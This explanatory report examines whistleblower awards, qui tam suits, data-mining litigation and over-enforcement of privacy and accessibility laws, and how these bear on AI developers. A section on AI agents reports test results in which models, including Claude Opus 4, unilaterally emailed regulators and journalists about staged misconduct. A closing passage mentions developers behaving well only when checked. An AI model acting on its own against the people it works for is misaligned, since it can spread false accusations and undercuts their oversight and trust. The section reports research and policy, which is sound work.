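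The odds of an award are already poor. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and gave awards to 48 people, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. That is roughly one award for every 560 tips, although awards are usually for tips from earlier years. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) reports 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026, up from $60 million. An award also requires a successful case, and the SEC (2026) filed only 348 enforcement actions that year, 113 of which followed from earlier convictions or orders. AI can therefore increase the number of good tips without increasing the number of cases that lead to awards.

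Analysts who hope for an award also have a reason not to speak publicly. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* reports that a federal appeals court recently upheld the SEC's denial of an award to a man who told a journalist about possible foreign bribery but did not tell the SEC until its investigation was well under way. A watchdog that publishes its findings immediately, as the Midas Project does, puts pressure on the developer's reputation, but its staff may lose their chance of an award. The organization itself could not claim one, because only individuals count as whistleblowers under the SEC's programme.

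### How a private person sues for the government

The False Claims Act, which dates from 1863, makes people and companies that knowingly submit false claims for federal money liable for three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person can sue on the government's behalf, in what is called a qui tam suit. The plaintiff doesn't have to have been harmed, because the suit is over the government's loss.

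The plaintiff files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret from the defendant and the public, and gives the evidence to the Justice Department. The department has 60 days to investigate, but courts often extend this to a year or more. The department can then take over the case, leave the plaintiff to pursue it alone, or ask the court to dismiss it. A successful plaintiff normally receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. If a hospital overcharged the government by $10 million and had to pay $30 million, the plaintiff would normally get at least $4.5 million.

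Congress created the public disclosure bar to avoid paying people for repeating the news. A court normally dismisses a suit if federal reports, federal hearings or the news media have already disclosed substantially the same allegations or transactions. The suit can continue if the plaintiff has independent knowledge that materially adds to what is public, or if the government opposes dismissal. When the government joins a case based mainly on such disclosures, the plaintiff's share falls to at most 10%, according to TAF Coalition's *The Unconventional Relator*. TAF, which supports whistleblowers, argues that Congress would have made the bar absolute if it had wanted to exclude outsiders who analyse data.

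Judges apply the bar unevenly. Relator LLC (a relator is the plaintiff in a qui tam suit) has sued several businesses over pandemic loans. In February 2026, a California judge let its suit against an electrical contractor accused of misstating its number of employees proceed (Bloomberg Law, *California Electrical Contractor Unable to Stop PPP Fraud Suit*, 2026). The same month, another California judge dismissed its suit against a golf club because a government website and a magazine contained everything needed to support the claim (Bloomberg Tax, *California Golf Club Defeats Whistleblower’s PPP Fraud Claims*, 2026).

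A July 2026 ruling by the federal appeals court for the western states helps outside analysts. Orrick's *Ninth Circuit finds False Claims Act public disclosure bar did not preclude* (2026) reports that a government website showed a mortgage lender had received a loan of nearly $5 million from a programme that generally excluded lenders. The court held that this did not disclose the alleged fraud, because some lenders qualified for exceptions. It also refused to treat the lender's own website as "news media", although some lower courts had treated company websites that way. A California developer therefore probably could not defeat a suit just by showing that its system card was online.

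The Justice Department can also end a suit it doesn't want. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that the department may do so even if it first declined to join the suit, and that judges should nearly always grant its request. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2020) reported that the department had used this power against some data-based suits, particularly where the plaintiff had gathered information dubiously, but that many others went ahead.

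Some defendants argue that the Constitution does not let private parties enforce federal law this way. A federal judge in Florida accepted that argument in 2024. In December 2025, Judge Rita Lin in California rejected it while dismissing another Relator LLC suit for lack of detail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Rejects PPP False Claims Act Suit, Article II Challenge* (2025).

### When unusual numbers are not enough

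Integra Med Analytics, a data analysis company, sued the Baylor Scott & White hospitals in Texas over their bills to Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. It examined claims from 2011 to 2017 and found that Baylor recorded three serious secondary diagnoses, including severe malnutrition, much more often than other hospitals. Such diagnoses can add thousands of dollars to a bill. Integra alleged $61.8 million in false claims and argued that differences in patients, doctors and regions could not explain the pattern.

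In *USA v. Baylor Scott & White Health, et al* (2020), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Integra's suit. Medicare had changed its rules in 2007 and encouraged hospitals to record the diagnoses at issue more fully, so Baylor might have adapted sooner than its competitors. Integra's own figures supported that explanation. Other hospitals' rates rose every year, and by 2017 they recorded severe malnutrition more often than Baylor had in 2015. A former employee said that staff faced pressure to bill unethically, but the complaint included no details of what anyone had told them to do.

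The court left open the use of statistics in a fraud complaint, but held that they are insufficient if they also fit an obvious lawful explanation, and that the complaint needs particular details as well. Another appeals court ended Integra's similar suit against the Providence hospitals in 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Providence Health Gets Medicare Fraud Case Tossed* (2021). That court wrote that Providence might just have been "more effective at properly coding" than others, as quoted by AHA (2021), a hospital association that had supported the defence. The two rulings carry limited weight as precedent because the courts did not publish them as binding opinions.

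Data-based claims do better when other evidence supports them. The Fifth Circuit contrasted the Baylor case with another Integra suit, in which a therapist recalled being told to record 15 minutes for an evaluation that took 45 and bill the rest as therapy. It also cited a 2016 customs case in which an outside company combined statistics about unmarked pipe fittings with photographs, shipping records and a witness.

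Analysts studying AI developers would face the same problem as Integra. If one developer reports far fewer losses of control over its agents than its competitors do, it may be hiding them, or it may be better at preventing them. The difference justifies an investigation, but a plaintiff has to allege specifics of the fraud before a court will order the developer to hand over its records.

### The surge in suits by data miners

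Private plaintiffs filed 980 False Claims Act suits in fiscal 2024, 1,297 in fiscal 2025, and more than 780 in roughly the first half of fiscal 2026. The Justice Department's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026) attributes much of the increase to "data miners", people and companies that search public data for signs of fraud. They have filed more than 45% of the suits since fiscal 2024.

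The quality of these suits is harder to judge. The Justice Department reports about 840 settlements and judgments over pandemic relief, worth more than $850 million, and says that over three-quarters came from cases it started itself. It infers that private suits succeeded less often. That may be true, but the department doesn't say how many cases each side started, so their success rates can't be compared. Many recent private suits have also had little time to finish.

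Private suits can succeed even when the government declines to join them. Such cases accounted for $2.29 billion of the $5.34 billion recovered through private suits in fiscal 2025, according to TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*. These totals include suits by insiders, who can supply details that data miners lack.

In *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026), defence lawyers say allegations that once took a paragraph now run to 10 or 20 pages, apparently with AI's help, and take longer to rebut. One lawyer's client was subpoenaed because the government itself had misread data in which the client looked unusual. The client's explanation seems to have ended the investigation, but the client still had to answer the subpoena.

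The Justice Department has responded by trying to assess the analysts as well as their suits. Under FOCUS, which it launched in April 2026, it invites data miners to explain their methods and gives priority to those who check for innocent explanations and understand the programme's rules. It explicitly welcomes newcomers who use advanced AI.

### Which violations by AI developers could pay

Both laws protect money rather than safety, so a false statement about safety qualifies only if it misled investors or helped obtain federal funds. Securities fraud rules also cover private share sales, so a developer that isn't listed on a stock exchange can still break them.

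| Violation | SEC award | False Claims Act suit |
|---|---|---|
| Telling investors that every model passes an outside safety test when some don't | Possible, if the claim mattered to investors | No, unless the developer also used it to obtain federal money |
| Billing a federal agency for a safeguard that was never switched on | Only if investors were misled too | Possible |
| A system card that contradicts the developer's framework | Unlikely, since both documents are easy to find and compare | Only if a federal contract required the developer to follow the framework |
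| Failing to report an incident to California | No | No |
| A chatbot without the required notice | No | No |

An analyst who tests a model may have a better claim to an SEC award than one who compares documents. Ten thousand recorded conversations with a chatbot are new, nonpublic information, so they could arguably count as independent knowledge. They would help the analyst's claim if, for example, a developer had told investors that its model almost never gave instructions for making weapons, and the tests showed otherwise.

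Government contracts could lead to much larger awards. Suppose a developer bills the Defense Department $50 million for a model while knowingly omitting a safeguard the contract requires. If a court treats the whole payment as the government's loss, the developer owes triple that amount, or $150 million, 150 times the cap in SB 53. A plaintiff who won without the government's help would receive $37.5 million to $45 million. The plaintiff would have to prove that the developer knew about the omission and that it mattered to the government's decision to pay. An employee is much more likely to bring such a case than an outsider, who may not be able to read the contract.

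Some deals are too cheap for triple damages to matter. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. Triple damages on a $1 loss are $3, so nearly all the money recovered would come from the penalty of about $14,000 or more for each false claim.

### Protection without payment

SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, give each person who makes a report monthly updates, and tell their officers and directors about reports at least quarterly.

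An engineer on a product team who happens to find a falsified test result may fall outside that definition. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation to the government, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that doesn't involve a violation of the law. Neither law gives the same protection to an employee who goes straight to a journalist.

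The European Union's AI Act relies on an older whistleblower directive, which has covered violations of the Act since August 2, 2026. The directive protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants. They can report directly to an authority, which generally has three months, or six in justified cases, to tell them what it has done. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive covers information that people acquire through their work, so it does not protect an outside analyst who has only read a system card, though such an analyst does not have to fear retaliation from the company as an employer.

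Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors throughout the AI industry. People who lost their jobs for reporting a violation or a serious danger could complain to the Labor Department and then sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Employers could not force these disputes into arbitration.

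None of the three pays an award. SB 53 lets a judge order the developer to pay the legal costs of an employee who sues it successfully, but this doesn't reward the tip. Copying the SEC's terms would not help much, because the SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million, so a single penalty of exactly $1 million would not qualify. Even without that threshold, a 30% award would be $300,000, which is little to an engineer with millions of dollars in company shares. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticize it or risk losing their vested shares. The company dropped the practice, but the episode showed how much money a developer can threaten to take from its staff.

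The SEC programme may exclude some of the people who know most. Employees whose main duties are compliance or internal audit generally cannot claim an award for what they learn at work, though the eCFR lists exceptions, including one for employees who reported the problem inside the company and then waited 120 days. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities probably isn't a compliance employee, but someone who checks whether the company follows its framework may be.

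### Sorting internal records with AI

An insider can often access far more records than one person can read. Suppose an employee can open 200,000 messages, of which 100 concern a skipped safety test. Reading them all at one a minute would take more than 3,300 hours. A model that found 90 of the relevant messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would leave about 2,090 to read, which would take about 35 hours. The model could also sort those messages by date and show who knew the test had been skipped before the release, the kind of detail that Integra's complaint lacked.

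Putting the messages into a commercial chatbot, however, sends the employer's secrets to another company, perhaps a direct competitor. Federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation, but a chatbot is neither. The employee could use the developer's own internal model instead, but the developer can read the logs.

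Whistleblowers also take a legal risk if they copy too much. In 2011 a federal appeals court let a defence contractor pursue a claim against a former employee who had taken almost 11 gigabytes of files for a False Claims Act suit, because she had copied them indiscriminately. AI makes it tempting to copy everything and sort it later, but under the court's reasoning people are safer if they take only what their claim needs.

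A large collection will probably contain messages to and from the company's lawyers too. The SEC generally does not count information from privileged communications, or information that a court finds someone obtained by committing a crime. An employee may not know that a model's summary draws on a privileged email. The employee's own questions to the model may not stay private either. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York held that a criminal defendant's exchanges with a chatbot were not privileged, even though he later shared them with his lawyers. The employee is safer seeing a lawyer first and letting the lawyer choose the tool.

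### AI systems that report on their own

An AI agent with access to a company's files and email could report wrongdoing without any human whistleblower. Agents sometimes do this in tests, and one benchmark, SnitchBench, measures how often they contact authorities or the media after seeing evidence of serious harm, according to *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026). In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had emailed regulators and journalists in simulated cases of serious wrongdoing when it had the necessary tools and was told to act boldly.

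*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on ordinary office tasks with files that contained staged misconduct. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. They rose substantially when the instructions encouraged the agent to act morally, and fell when the task was more complex or the agent had other obvious ways to respond. Newer models may behave differently, but the results suggest that a sentence in an agent's instructions can affect whether it reports a crime.

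The argument for letting AI agents report wrongdoing is that they can read records no person has time for and have no job to lose. The main argument against it is that they make mistakes and often have incomplete information. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks, ten of which involve serious wrongdoing. If they report nine of those ten and wrongly report one in every thousand of the rest, authorities will receive nine true accusations and about 1,000 false ones. Someone could also plant a forged document to make an agent accuse an innocent person. And companies that expect their software to contact the police will keep it away from their most revealing records.

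Anthropic holds that unauthorized reporting by an AI could be justified in principle, but that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough and society has no system for handling such reports. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 therefore asks Claude to rule out such reporting for now. Claude may still raise concerns with the people it works for or decline to continue.

A compromise is to let an AI agent alert a named person, such as a compliance officer or an outside auditor, who checks the evidence before anyone else sees it. That would remove many false accusations, but it works badly if the officer answers to the manager who is breaking the law. AI developers also train the agents that work in their own offices, so a developer with something to hide could train them not to report it. An outside auditor would need to test whether the agents still report violations.

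## When cheap detection leads to too much enforcement

Cheap detection can produce too much enforcement in three ways. Lawyers can extract payments from companies that broke no law, because defending against a weak claim costs more than settling it. Courts can award sums far larger than a minor breach warrants. And agencies or private plaintiffs can start to punish every breach of a rule whose drafters assumed that most breaches would go unpunished. The right remedy depends on the cause. A judge who quickly dismisses weak claims protects innocent companies, but can do little for a company that broke a badly designed rule.

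### What a weak claim is worth

A claim for $50,000 with a 5% chance of success is worth $2,500 on average. No sensible lawyer will bring it if doing so costs $20,000. If software cuts that cost to $1,000, such claims earn an average profit of $1,500 each, even though 19 out of 20 fail.

The defendant's costs can make the same claim far more valuable. A company that expects to spend $30,000 on its defence and to lose another $2,500 on average saves money by settling for anything under $32,500. The plaintiff gains from any offer above $1,500. If they split the difference, the company pays $17,000, nearly seven times what the claim is worth on its merits.

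The plaintiff may not even intend to go to trial. If filing costs $1,000 but a trial would cost another $19,000, the threat of a trial is a bluff. But a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, so it has to pay a lawyer to respond before it can find out whether the plaintiff will give up.

Cheaper defence would shrink these settlements. If AI cut the company's costs to $5,000, the most it would pay would fall to $7,500 and the midpoint to $4,500. A company that expects many claims can also fight every one to deter lawyers from bringing more. That strategy may suit a large AI developer with its own legal department, but not a plumber who receives one letter.

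### Website tracking and California's wiretap law

Plumbers do receive such letters. The California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA) dates from 1967, when legislators were worried about telephone eavesdropping. In 2015 the legislature added a ban on using a "pen register" without a court order. A pen register records the number or address someone contacts, but not what they say. Plaintiffs' lawyers argue that a website breaks this rule when its code makes a visitor's browser send its IP address, which identifies the internet connection, to an advertising company. The law sets damages of $5,000 per violation, and the plaintiff doesn't have to show any loss.

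The clean-browser test for cookies can also show, within seconds, which outside companies receive a website visitor's data. *How AI Is Helping Legal Teams*, an article by Hughes from the case-finding company Darrow, describes how AI can then compare the trackers' behaviour with the privacy policies of the website and the data broker. The test alone would flag both a hospital that sends details of patients' appointments to Meta and a bakery that counts visitors to its website.

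Most figures on these lawsuits come from the Alliance for Legal Fairness, which a privacy lawyer and lobbyist set up in 2024 to reform the wiretap law. He is also general counsel of an industry coalition backed by Amazon, Google and Meta (CalMatters, 2026). The Alliance, which sponsored the bill, says the number of lawsuits rose from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 some 18 months later, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 690* (2026). It also claims that tens of thousands of businesses and other organizations have received demand letters.

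Darrow, which sells to plaintiffs' lawyers, analysed part of the first quarter's filings and identified only 128 federal class actions over website tracking, 88 of them in California. But it left out individual claims and state court cases. Even the Alliance's figure may be incomplete, since lawsuit counts appear to miss many thousands of arbitrations, according to the law firm Fenwick.

The Alliance says that a handful of firms filed 70% of the cases, and that one Los Angeles lawyer targeted about 40 plumbing, heating and air-conditioning companies around Sacramento. The plaintiff in all of those cases was another lawyer, who had visited the companies' websites but never been a customer. State Senator Anna Caballero, who wrote the bill, said that the typical target couldn't afford to litigate but could pay "a couple thousand dollars". At $2,000 each, 40 settlements would bring in $80,000.

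Larger defendants pay more. The Los Angeles Times faced billions of dollars in potential damages and agreed this year to a class settlement of $3.85 million. The Alliance also cites 64 healthcare class actions in which lawyers' fees averaged over $2 million per case and each class member recovered an average of $17.67. Here the Alliance compares the fees for a whole case with one person's recovery, as Goldberg and Hansen did with the Illinois figures. At that average, a class of 200,000 people would receive about $3.5 million in total.

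Some of these claims have a legal basis. Most federal trial judges in California have let pen-register claims over third-party trackers proceed, while state trial judges have mostly dismissed them, and no California appeals court has published a ruling on the question. The committee's analysis concludes that the better reading of the statute covers online activity. If so, many of the defendants broke the law as written, and the problem is a $5,000 penalty for what the analysis calls the "ordinary and benign operation of websites".

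There seems to be no good measurement of whether websites now track people less. Some companies added cookie banners in response to the lawsuits, but not all the banners work. Plaintiffs have begun to sue websites that set cookies after a visitor refuses them, and most of these suits have survived early attempts to dismiss them, according to *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026). A broken banner is arguably worse than none, because it leads visitors to believe their refusal worked.

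### Lawsuits over website accessibility

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires businesses that serve the public to accommodate people with disabilities, and many courts apply it to websites. Many blind people browse with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud but works badly if the page's code lacks the right labels. Automated scanners check for such faults, including photographs without a text description and search boxes without a label, but they can't reliably show on their own whether a blind customer could complete a purchase.

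Launey and Vu (2026), who defend companies against these claims at the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, counted the federal lawsuits:

| Year | Federal website accessibility lawsuits |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 814 |
| 2018 | 2,258 |
| 2020 | 2,523 |
| 2022 | 3,255 |
| 2024 | 2,452 |
| 2025 | 3,117 |

The biggest jump came in 2018, years before language models were useful for this work, so they did not start the increase. Launey and Vu think that lawyers new to the field probably drove the increase in 2025, though AI may add to it. Other kinds of federal consumer-protection suits also reached a ten-year high that year, and Law360's *FCRA, TCPA Drive Consumer Protection Suits To 10-Year High* reports that the data company Lex Machina expects AI tools to keep the number of suits high.

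Counts that include state courts are higher but less certain. UsableNet, which sells accessibility services and so benefits from companies' fear of lawsuits, reported about 4,600 federal and state cases in 2023. ADA Compliance Pros points out that UsableNet has published two figures for 2025, 4,928 and "more than 5,000".

UsableNet also reports that ten law firms and about 25 repeat plaintiffs accounted for 84% of the 2023 cases. In its *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026), the industry site Accessibility.com counted 160 federal suits for the month. Repeat plaintiffs had brought 97% of the 92 suits it reviewed, and a single law firm had filed 34%. One plaintiff had 117 earlier cases.

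Most of these cases settle early because litigating typically costs far more than settling, as Business Law Today's *Digital Accessibility Under Title III of the ADA* explains. The parties usually keep the amount confidential, so there is no reliable figure for a typical settlement. The ADA gives private plaintiffs no damages, only a court order and their legal fees, although some state laws add damages. The prospect of legal fees can therefore be enough to produce a wave of lawsuits, even without fixed damages, if each case is cheap to find and file.

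Websites in general have barely improved. *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on detecting and repairing accessibility faults, reports that the accessibility organization WebAIM scanned about a million home pages in February 2024 and found faults on 95.9% of them, with an average of 56.8 per page. Access Risk Snapshot reports that in 2026 the share was still 95.9% and the average was 56.1.

This is partly because a company has only a tiny chance of being sued in a given year, even though anyone who scans its site will almost certainly find faults. If every federal lawsuit in 2025 had targeted a different faulty site in WebAIM's sample, plaintiffs would have sued about one in 300 of those sites.

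Evidence is mixed on whether sued companies made their sites more accessible. Archived pages suggest that Southwest Airlines and Priceline did so after lawsuits, while the evidence for AOL and the retailer Claire's is weaker. A quarter of the defendants in UsableNet's 2023 figures had faced an earlier accessibility suit. Practitioners at Equal Entry, an accessibility consultancy, say that companies often pay as small a settlement as they can and change nothing. According to the agency Blue Atlas Marketing, the Justice Department has criticized a settlement with the clothing retailer Fashion Nova for lacking any way to keep the company's site compliant afterwards.

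Some companies buy add-on widgets that vendors say will make a site accessible without rebuilding it. UsableNet counted 700 lawsuits in 2023 against companies whose sites had one.

### Violations that agencies had ignored

Defenders of private suits reply that many of these violations are real and that nobody else was pursuing them. For example, the wiretap law that plaintiffs used against bakeries was also the basis for a suit over Flo, an app in which women recorded their periods and sexual activity. Flo had promised to keep this information private, but sent it to Meta through Meta's software. A San Francisco jury found Meta liable, and the judge has signalled that damages could reach $8 billion. Meta has appealed.

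By the Alliance's own account, California's attorney general had never used the wiretap law against online activity. The attorney general enforced a newer privacy law, as in the Sephora case, but according to a legislative analysis, the office lacks the staff to police every website in the state. The Justice Department has never set a technical accessibility standard for private companies' websites, so businesses have had to rely on voluntary guidelines and court rulings.

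A long list of lawsuits from one plaintiff doesn't prove bad faith. A blind person who shops online will run into accessibility faults on most sites, and few blind people want to spend their time suing. If private lawyers stopped bringing such cases and no agency replaced them, companies would have even less reason to fix their sites.

This reply is strong for the Flo case and for a shop that blind people can't use, but much weaker for the Sacramento plumbers, whose visitors lost nothing that the plaintiffs could identify. It also doesn't justify a settlement that pays a lawyer and leaves the fault unfixed. A good remedy would discourage suits like those against the plumbers without protecting companies like Meta.

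### How damages multiply in Illinois

Illinois's 2008 biometric privacy law requires private companies to get written consent before collecting face scans, fingerprints or voiceprints. A violation costs $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or deliberately. An app that negligently scanned the faces of two million people in Illinois without consent could owe $2 billion, even if it kept the scans safe and deleted them the same day.

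For a time, the total could also grow with every use. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that the burger chain White Castle could violate the law each time an employee scanned a fingerprint, not just the first time. An employer with 1,000 workers who each clock in or out four times a day, 250 days a year, would collect a million scans a year and could owe $1 billion, or $1 million per worker. White Castle estimated that it could owe up to $17 billion, and eventually settled for $9.4 million.

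Under such laws, a company that faces even a small chance of ruin will pay a lot to avoid it. The court said that trial judges could award less than the maximum, and few expected White Castle to pay $17 billion. But if the company had put the chance of that award at one in a thousand, its expected loss would have been $17 million, well above the settlement.

In 2024 Illinois legislators limited each person to one recovery per company for repeated scans of the same kind. That cuts the example employer's exposure from $1 billion to $1 million. The app's exposure is still $2 billion because it comes from the number of users, as is usually the case for AI products.

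Some companies responded by keeping products out of the state. Sony did not sell Aibo, a robot dog that recognizes faces, in Illinois. Aibo would also scan the faces of its owner's visitors, and getting written consent from all of them would be impractical. Sony's decision deprived customers in Illinois of a product sold elsewhere, but whether it was over-deterrence depends on how much people should mind when a friend's robot dog scans their face.

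### The argument against perfect enforcement

Legislators often write a rule more broadly than they intend, because it is hard to list every harmless exception and they trust officials to ignore trivial breaches. The pen-register ban is an example. According to the committee's analysis, legislators in 2015 gave little or no thought to how the ban would apply online, and the Alliance pointed out that the Assembly's website also transmits IP addresses. If each visit counted as a violation, a small site with 10,000 visits from Californians would owe $50 million under full enforcement.

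Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, argues that AI's capacity to gather information and enforce rules will both strengthen and undermine legal institutions. There are three arguments against enforcing every rule fully. Rules catch conduct that their drafters never meant to punish. Legislators set some penalties high because they expected few offenders to be caught, consistent with the rule that a fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection (F = h/p). And even a conscientious large organization will make mistakes and occasionally break a detailed rule.

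The main argument against leniency is that it gives officials too much power. If nearly every company breaks a rule, an official can punish the one that criticized the governor and ignore the rest. Full enforcement also exposes bad rules. In 1869 President Ulysses Grant said that the most effective way to get a bad law repealed was to enforce it strictly. The pen-register ban fits his theory, since legislators left it alone for a decade and then voted unanimously to restrict it after thousands of lawsuits. But small businesses bore the cost of those lawsuits before the legislature acted.

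The conflict arises partly because a new tool can suddenly make an old rule easy to enforce, while the rule's breadth and penalties still reflect a time when enforcement was hard. An agency could scan everyone, publish what it finds and send warnings for the first year. That would give legislators time to fix the rule before anyone is penalized, but private plaintiffs have no reason to wait before suing.

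### What the remedies have achieved

**Cure periods** suit small faults that a company can fix quickly, and they worked for most companies that received notices under California's privacy law. The drawback is that a company can ignore the rule until it receives a notice. If breaking a rule saves a company $1,000 a month and an agency takes three years to find the breach, the company keeps $36,000 before it has to fix anything. If a scanner finds the breach in a month, the company keeps $1,000. Cheap detection therefore removes much of this drawback for visible breaches. Cure periods are a poor fit for harm that nobody can undo, such as a leak of health records.

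**Caps on damages** prevent ruinous awards but are hard to set well. Federal debt-collection law limits the statutory damages a class can collect to the lesser of $500,000 and 1% of the collector's net worth. The limit is $20,000 for a firm worth $2 million, which could pay that and stay in business, but only $500,000 for a firm worth $100 billion, which would hardly notice it. A cap that rose with the size of the company or the harm would work better for AI developers, because they vary enormously in size.

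**Requiring notice to an agency first** works only if the agency has the staff to respond. Since 2004 California has let workers sue for labour-law penalties on the state's behalf, after they notify a state agency and give it about two months to step in. The agency has investigated only a small share of the notices, so most of the suits could go ahead. In 2024 legislators added a better safeguard, which rewards companies for checking themselves. An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply, such as auditing its payroll, before it received a notice generally owes no more than 15% of the penalty.

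**Fee shifting** changes who pays the lawyers. The table shows a plaintiff's average profit or loss from taking a case to judgment, if the plaintiff spends $1,000 and the defendant $30,000:

| Who pays the legal costs | Weak claim ($50,000, 5% chance) | Strong claim ($2,000, 90% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Each side pays its own | $1,500 profit | $800 profit |
| The loser pays both sides' costs | $26,950 loss | $1,300 loss |
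| A losing defendant pays both, a losing plaintiff only its own | $1,550 profit | $1,700 profit |

Making the loser pay the winner's legal fees deters weak claims, but it also deters claims with a 90% chance of success. Fee rules that favour plaintiffs encourage both kinds of claim. The ADA's approach is a compromise, because judges normally make a losing plaintiff pay the defendant's legal fees only if the claim was frivolous. However, few cases get far enough for a judge to decide whether the claim was frivolous.

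Missouri, Utah and Georgia have passed laws against abusive accessibility filings, according to Level Access, another accessibility vendor. Vu, Launey and Ryan explain that Missouri's law gives the state's residents and attorney general a new way to fight such suits. The law took effect on August 28, 2026, so it is too early to judge how well it works. State laws also cannot change the federal ADA.

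Narrowing a law's definitions can nearly end a type of claim. Federal and state appeals courts in California have held that the ADA doesn't cover businesses that exist only online, and federal accessibility suits there fell from 360 in 2021 to four in 2025. But blind people in California now have little recourse under the ADA against online-only shops. Plaintiffs also still sue businesses with physical premises in state court, and lawyers have moved to friendlier states. Filings in New York's federal courts fell from 1,564 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, partly because judges there had begun to demand more evidence of injury, while filings in Florida doubled to 961.

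When Caballero introduced California's wiretap bill, SB 690, in March 2025, it would have exempted any "commercial business purpose". That version stalled in the Assembly. Privacy groups warned that it would legalize secret recording by technology companies. In July 2026, Caballero agreed to drop the exemption and instead end private lawsuits over pen registers on websites and apps. The legislature passed the new version with no opposing votes on August 28, according to Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026).

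Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 30 (WilmerHale, *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law*, 2026). The law reaches back two years, so it also ends pen-register claims in pending cases filed after the start of 2025. The conduct remains illegal, as the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) stresses, but only the attorney general can now bring a pen-register claim over it.

Pan and colleagues report that plaintiffs' firms are already switching to claims under the ban on intercepting the content of communications, federal wiretap law, and a state law on computer fraud, and to claims that a website deceived its visitors. Interception is harder to prove, because a plaintiff must show that someone captured the content of a message in transit. Some firms are also preparing a constitutional challenge to the new law's retroactive part, according to BakerHostetler. Newsom has urged legislators to extend the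 law's restrictions to other website-tracking claims (Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits*).

SB 690 therefore ended the easiest claims but did not affect the Flo case, which rests on a different part of the wiretap law. But a company can now run harmful trackers with little fear of a pen-register claim, unless the attorney general starts using a power the office had left unused. A private right limited to sensitive data, such as health or precise location, would have kept more of the useful suits.

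### Which AI duties carry the same risk

The risk of excessive enforcement is highest when a duty protects many users, carries fixed damages and is easy to check from outside.

| Duty | Many possible claimants | Fixed damages for private plaintiffs | Easy to scan for | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get consent for face scans and voiceprints (Illinois) | Yes | $1,000 or $5,000 | Often | Too much enforcement |
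| Get consent to record conversations (California) | Yes | $5,000 | Partly | Too much enforcement |
| Disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI (California) | Yes | $1,000 | Yes | Too much, if courts read "injury" loosely |
| Disclose that a chatbot is an AI (EU) | Yes | None | Yes | Modest either way |
| Publish and follow a frontier framework | No | None | Partly | Too little enforcement |
| Report serious incidents | No | None | No | Too little enforcement |
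| Avoid discrimination | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Too little enforcement |

AI assistants that listen to calls and meetings may be the most exposed to lawsuits. SB 690 left intact California's bans on interception and secret recording, which carry damages of $5,000 for each violation, so a million recorded conversations could in theory cost a company $5 billion. A 2025 class action accuses the transcription company Otter.ai of recording people in meetings without their consent. Claims over typed chats are harder to win under the secret-recording ban, because courts generally presume that people don't expect written messages online to stay confidential.

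If a companion chatbot never showed a million users the required notice, damages under SB 243 at $1,000 each would total $1 billion. But only people who have been injured can sue under the law, so a wave of lawsuits like the one over pen registers is unlikely. If courts decided that merely being misled about a chatbot was an injury, the law would become much more attractive to firms that scan for violations.

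The largest developers can also face fixed damages for breaches that are hard to see from outside. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. American copyright law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so Anthropic could in theory have owed up to about $75 billion. These were not trivial technical breaches, but the case shows how damages set per item can dominate a company's decision to settle.

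Discrimination has the opposite problem of too little enforcement. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), a study of litigation over algorithmic harm, notes that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, so people without access to a company's evidence may never sue. In its sample, government agencies and public interest organizations obtained such evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases. A scanner that makes missing notices easy to find may draw private lawyers further away from discrimination cases, because they can earn more per hour suing over missing notices.

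The frontier laws carry little risk of nuisance suits because they give private plaintiffs no damages to claim. Full enforcement could still be harsh, since a developer violates SB 53 whenever it fails to follow its own framework, even if a review is only a day late. Twenty such violations in a year would expose it to as much as $20 million in penalties, or 4% of revenue for the smallest of the large developers. But the act ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, and the attorney general can send a letter instead of seeking a penalty.

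## How developers adapt when violations are easy to find

A developer that expects outsiders to scan its documents for violations can scan them first and fix what it finds. AI makes this cheaper too, because models that look for violations can also do much of the compliance work. But a developer can also avoid being flagged without fixing anything, by promising less, running fewer tests, choosing its words for the software that will read them, or behaving well only when someone is checking.

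### Automating the work of compliance

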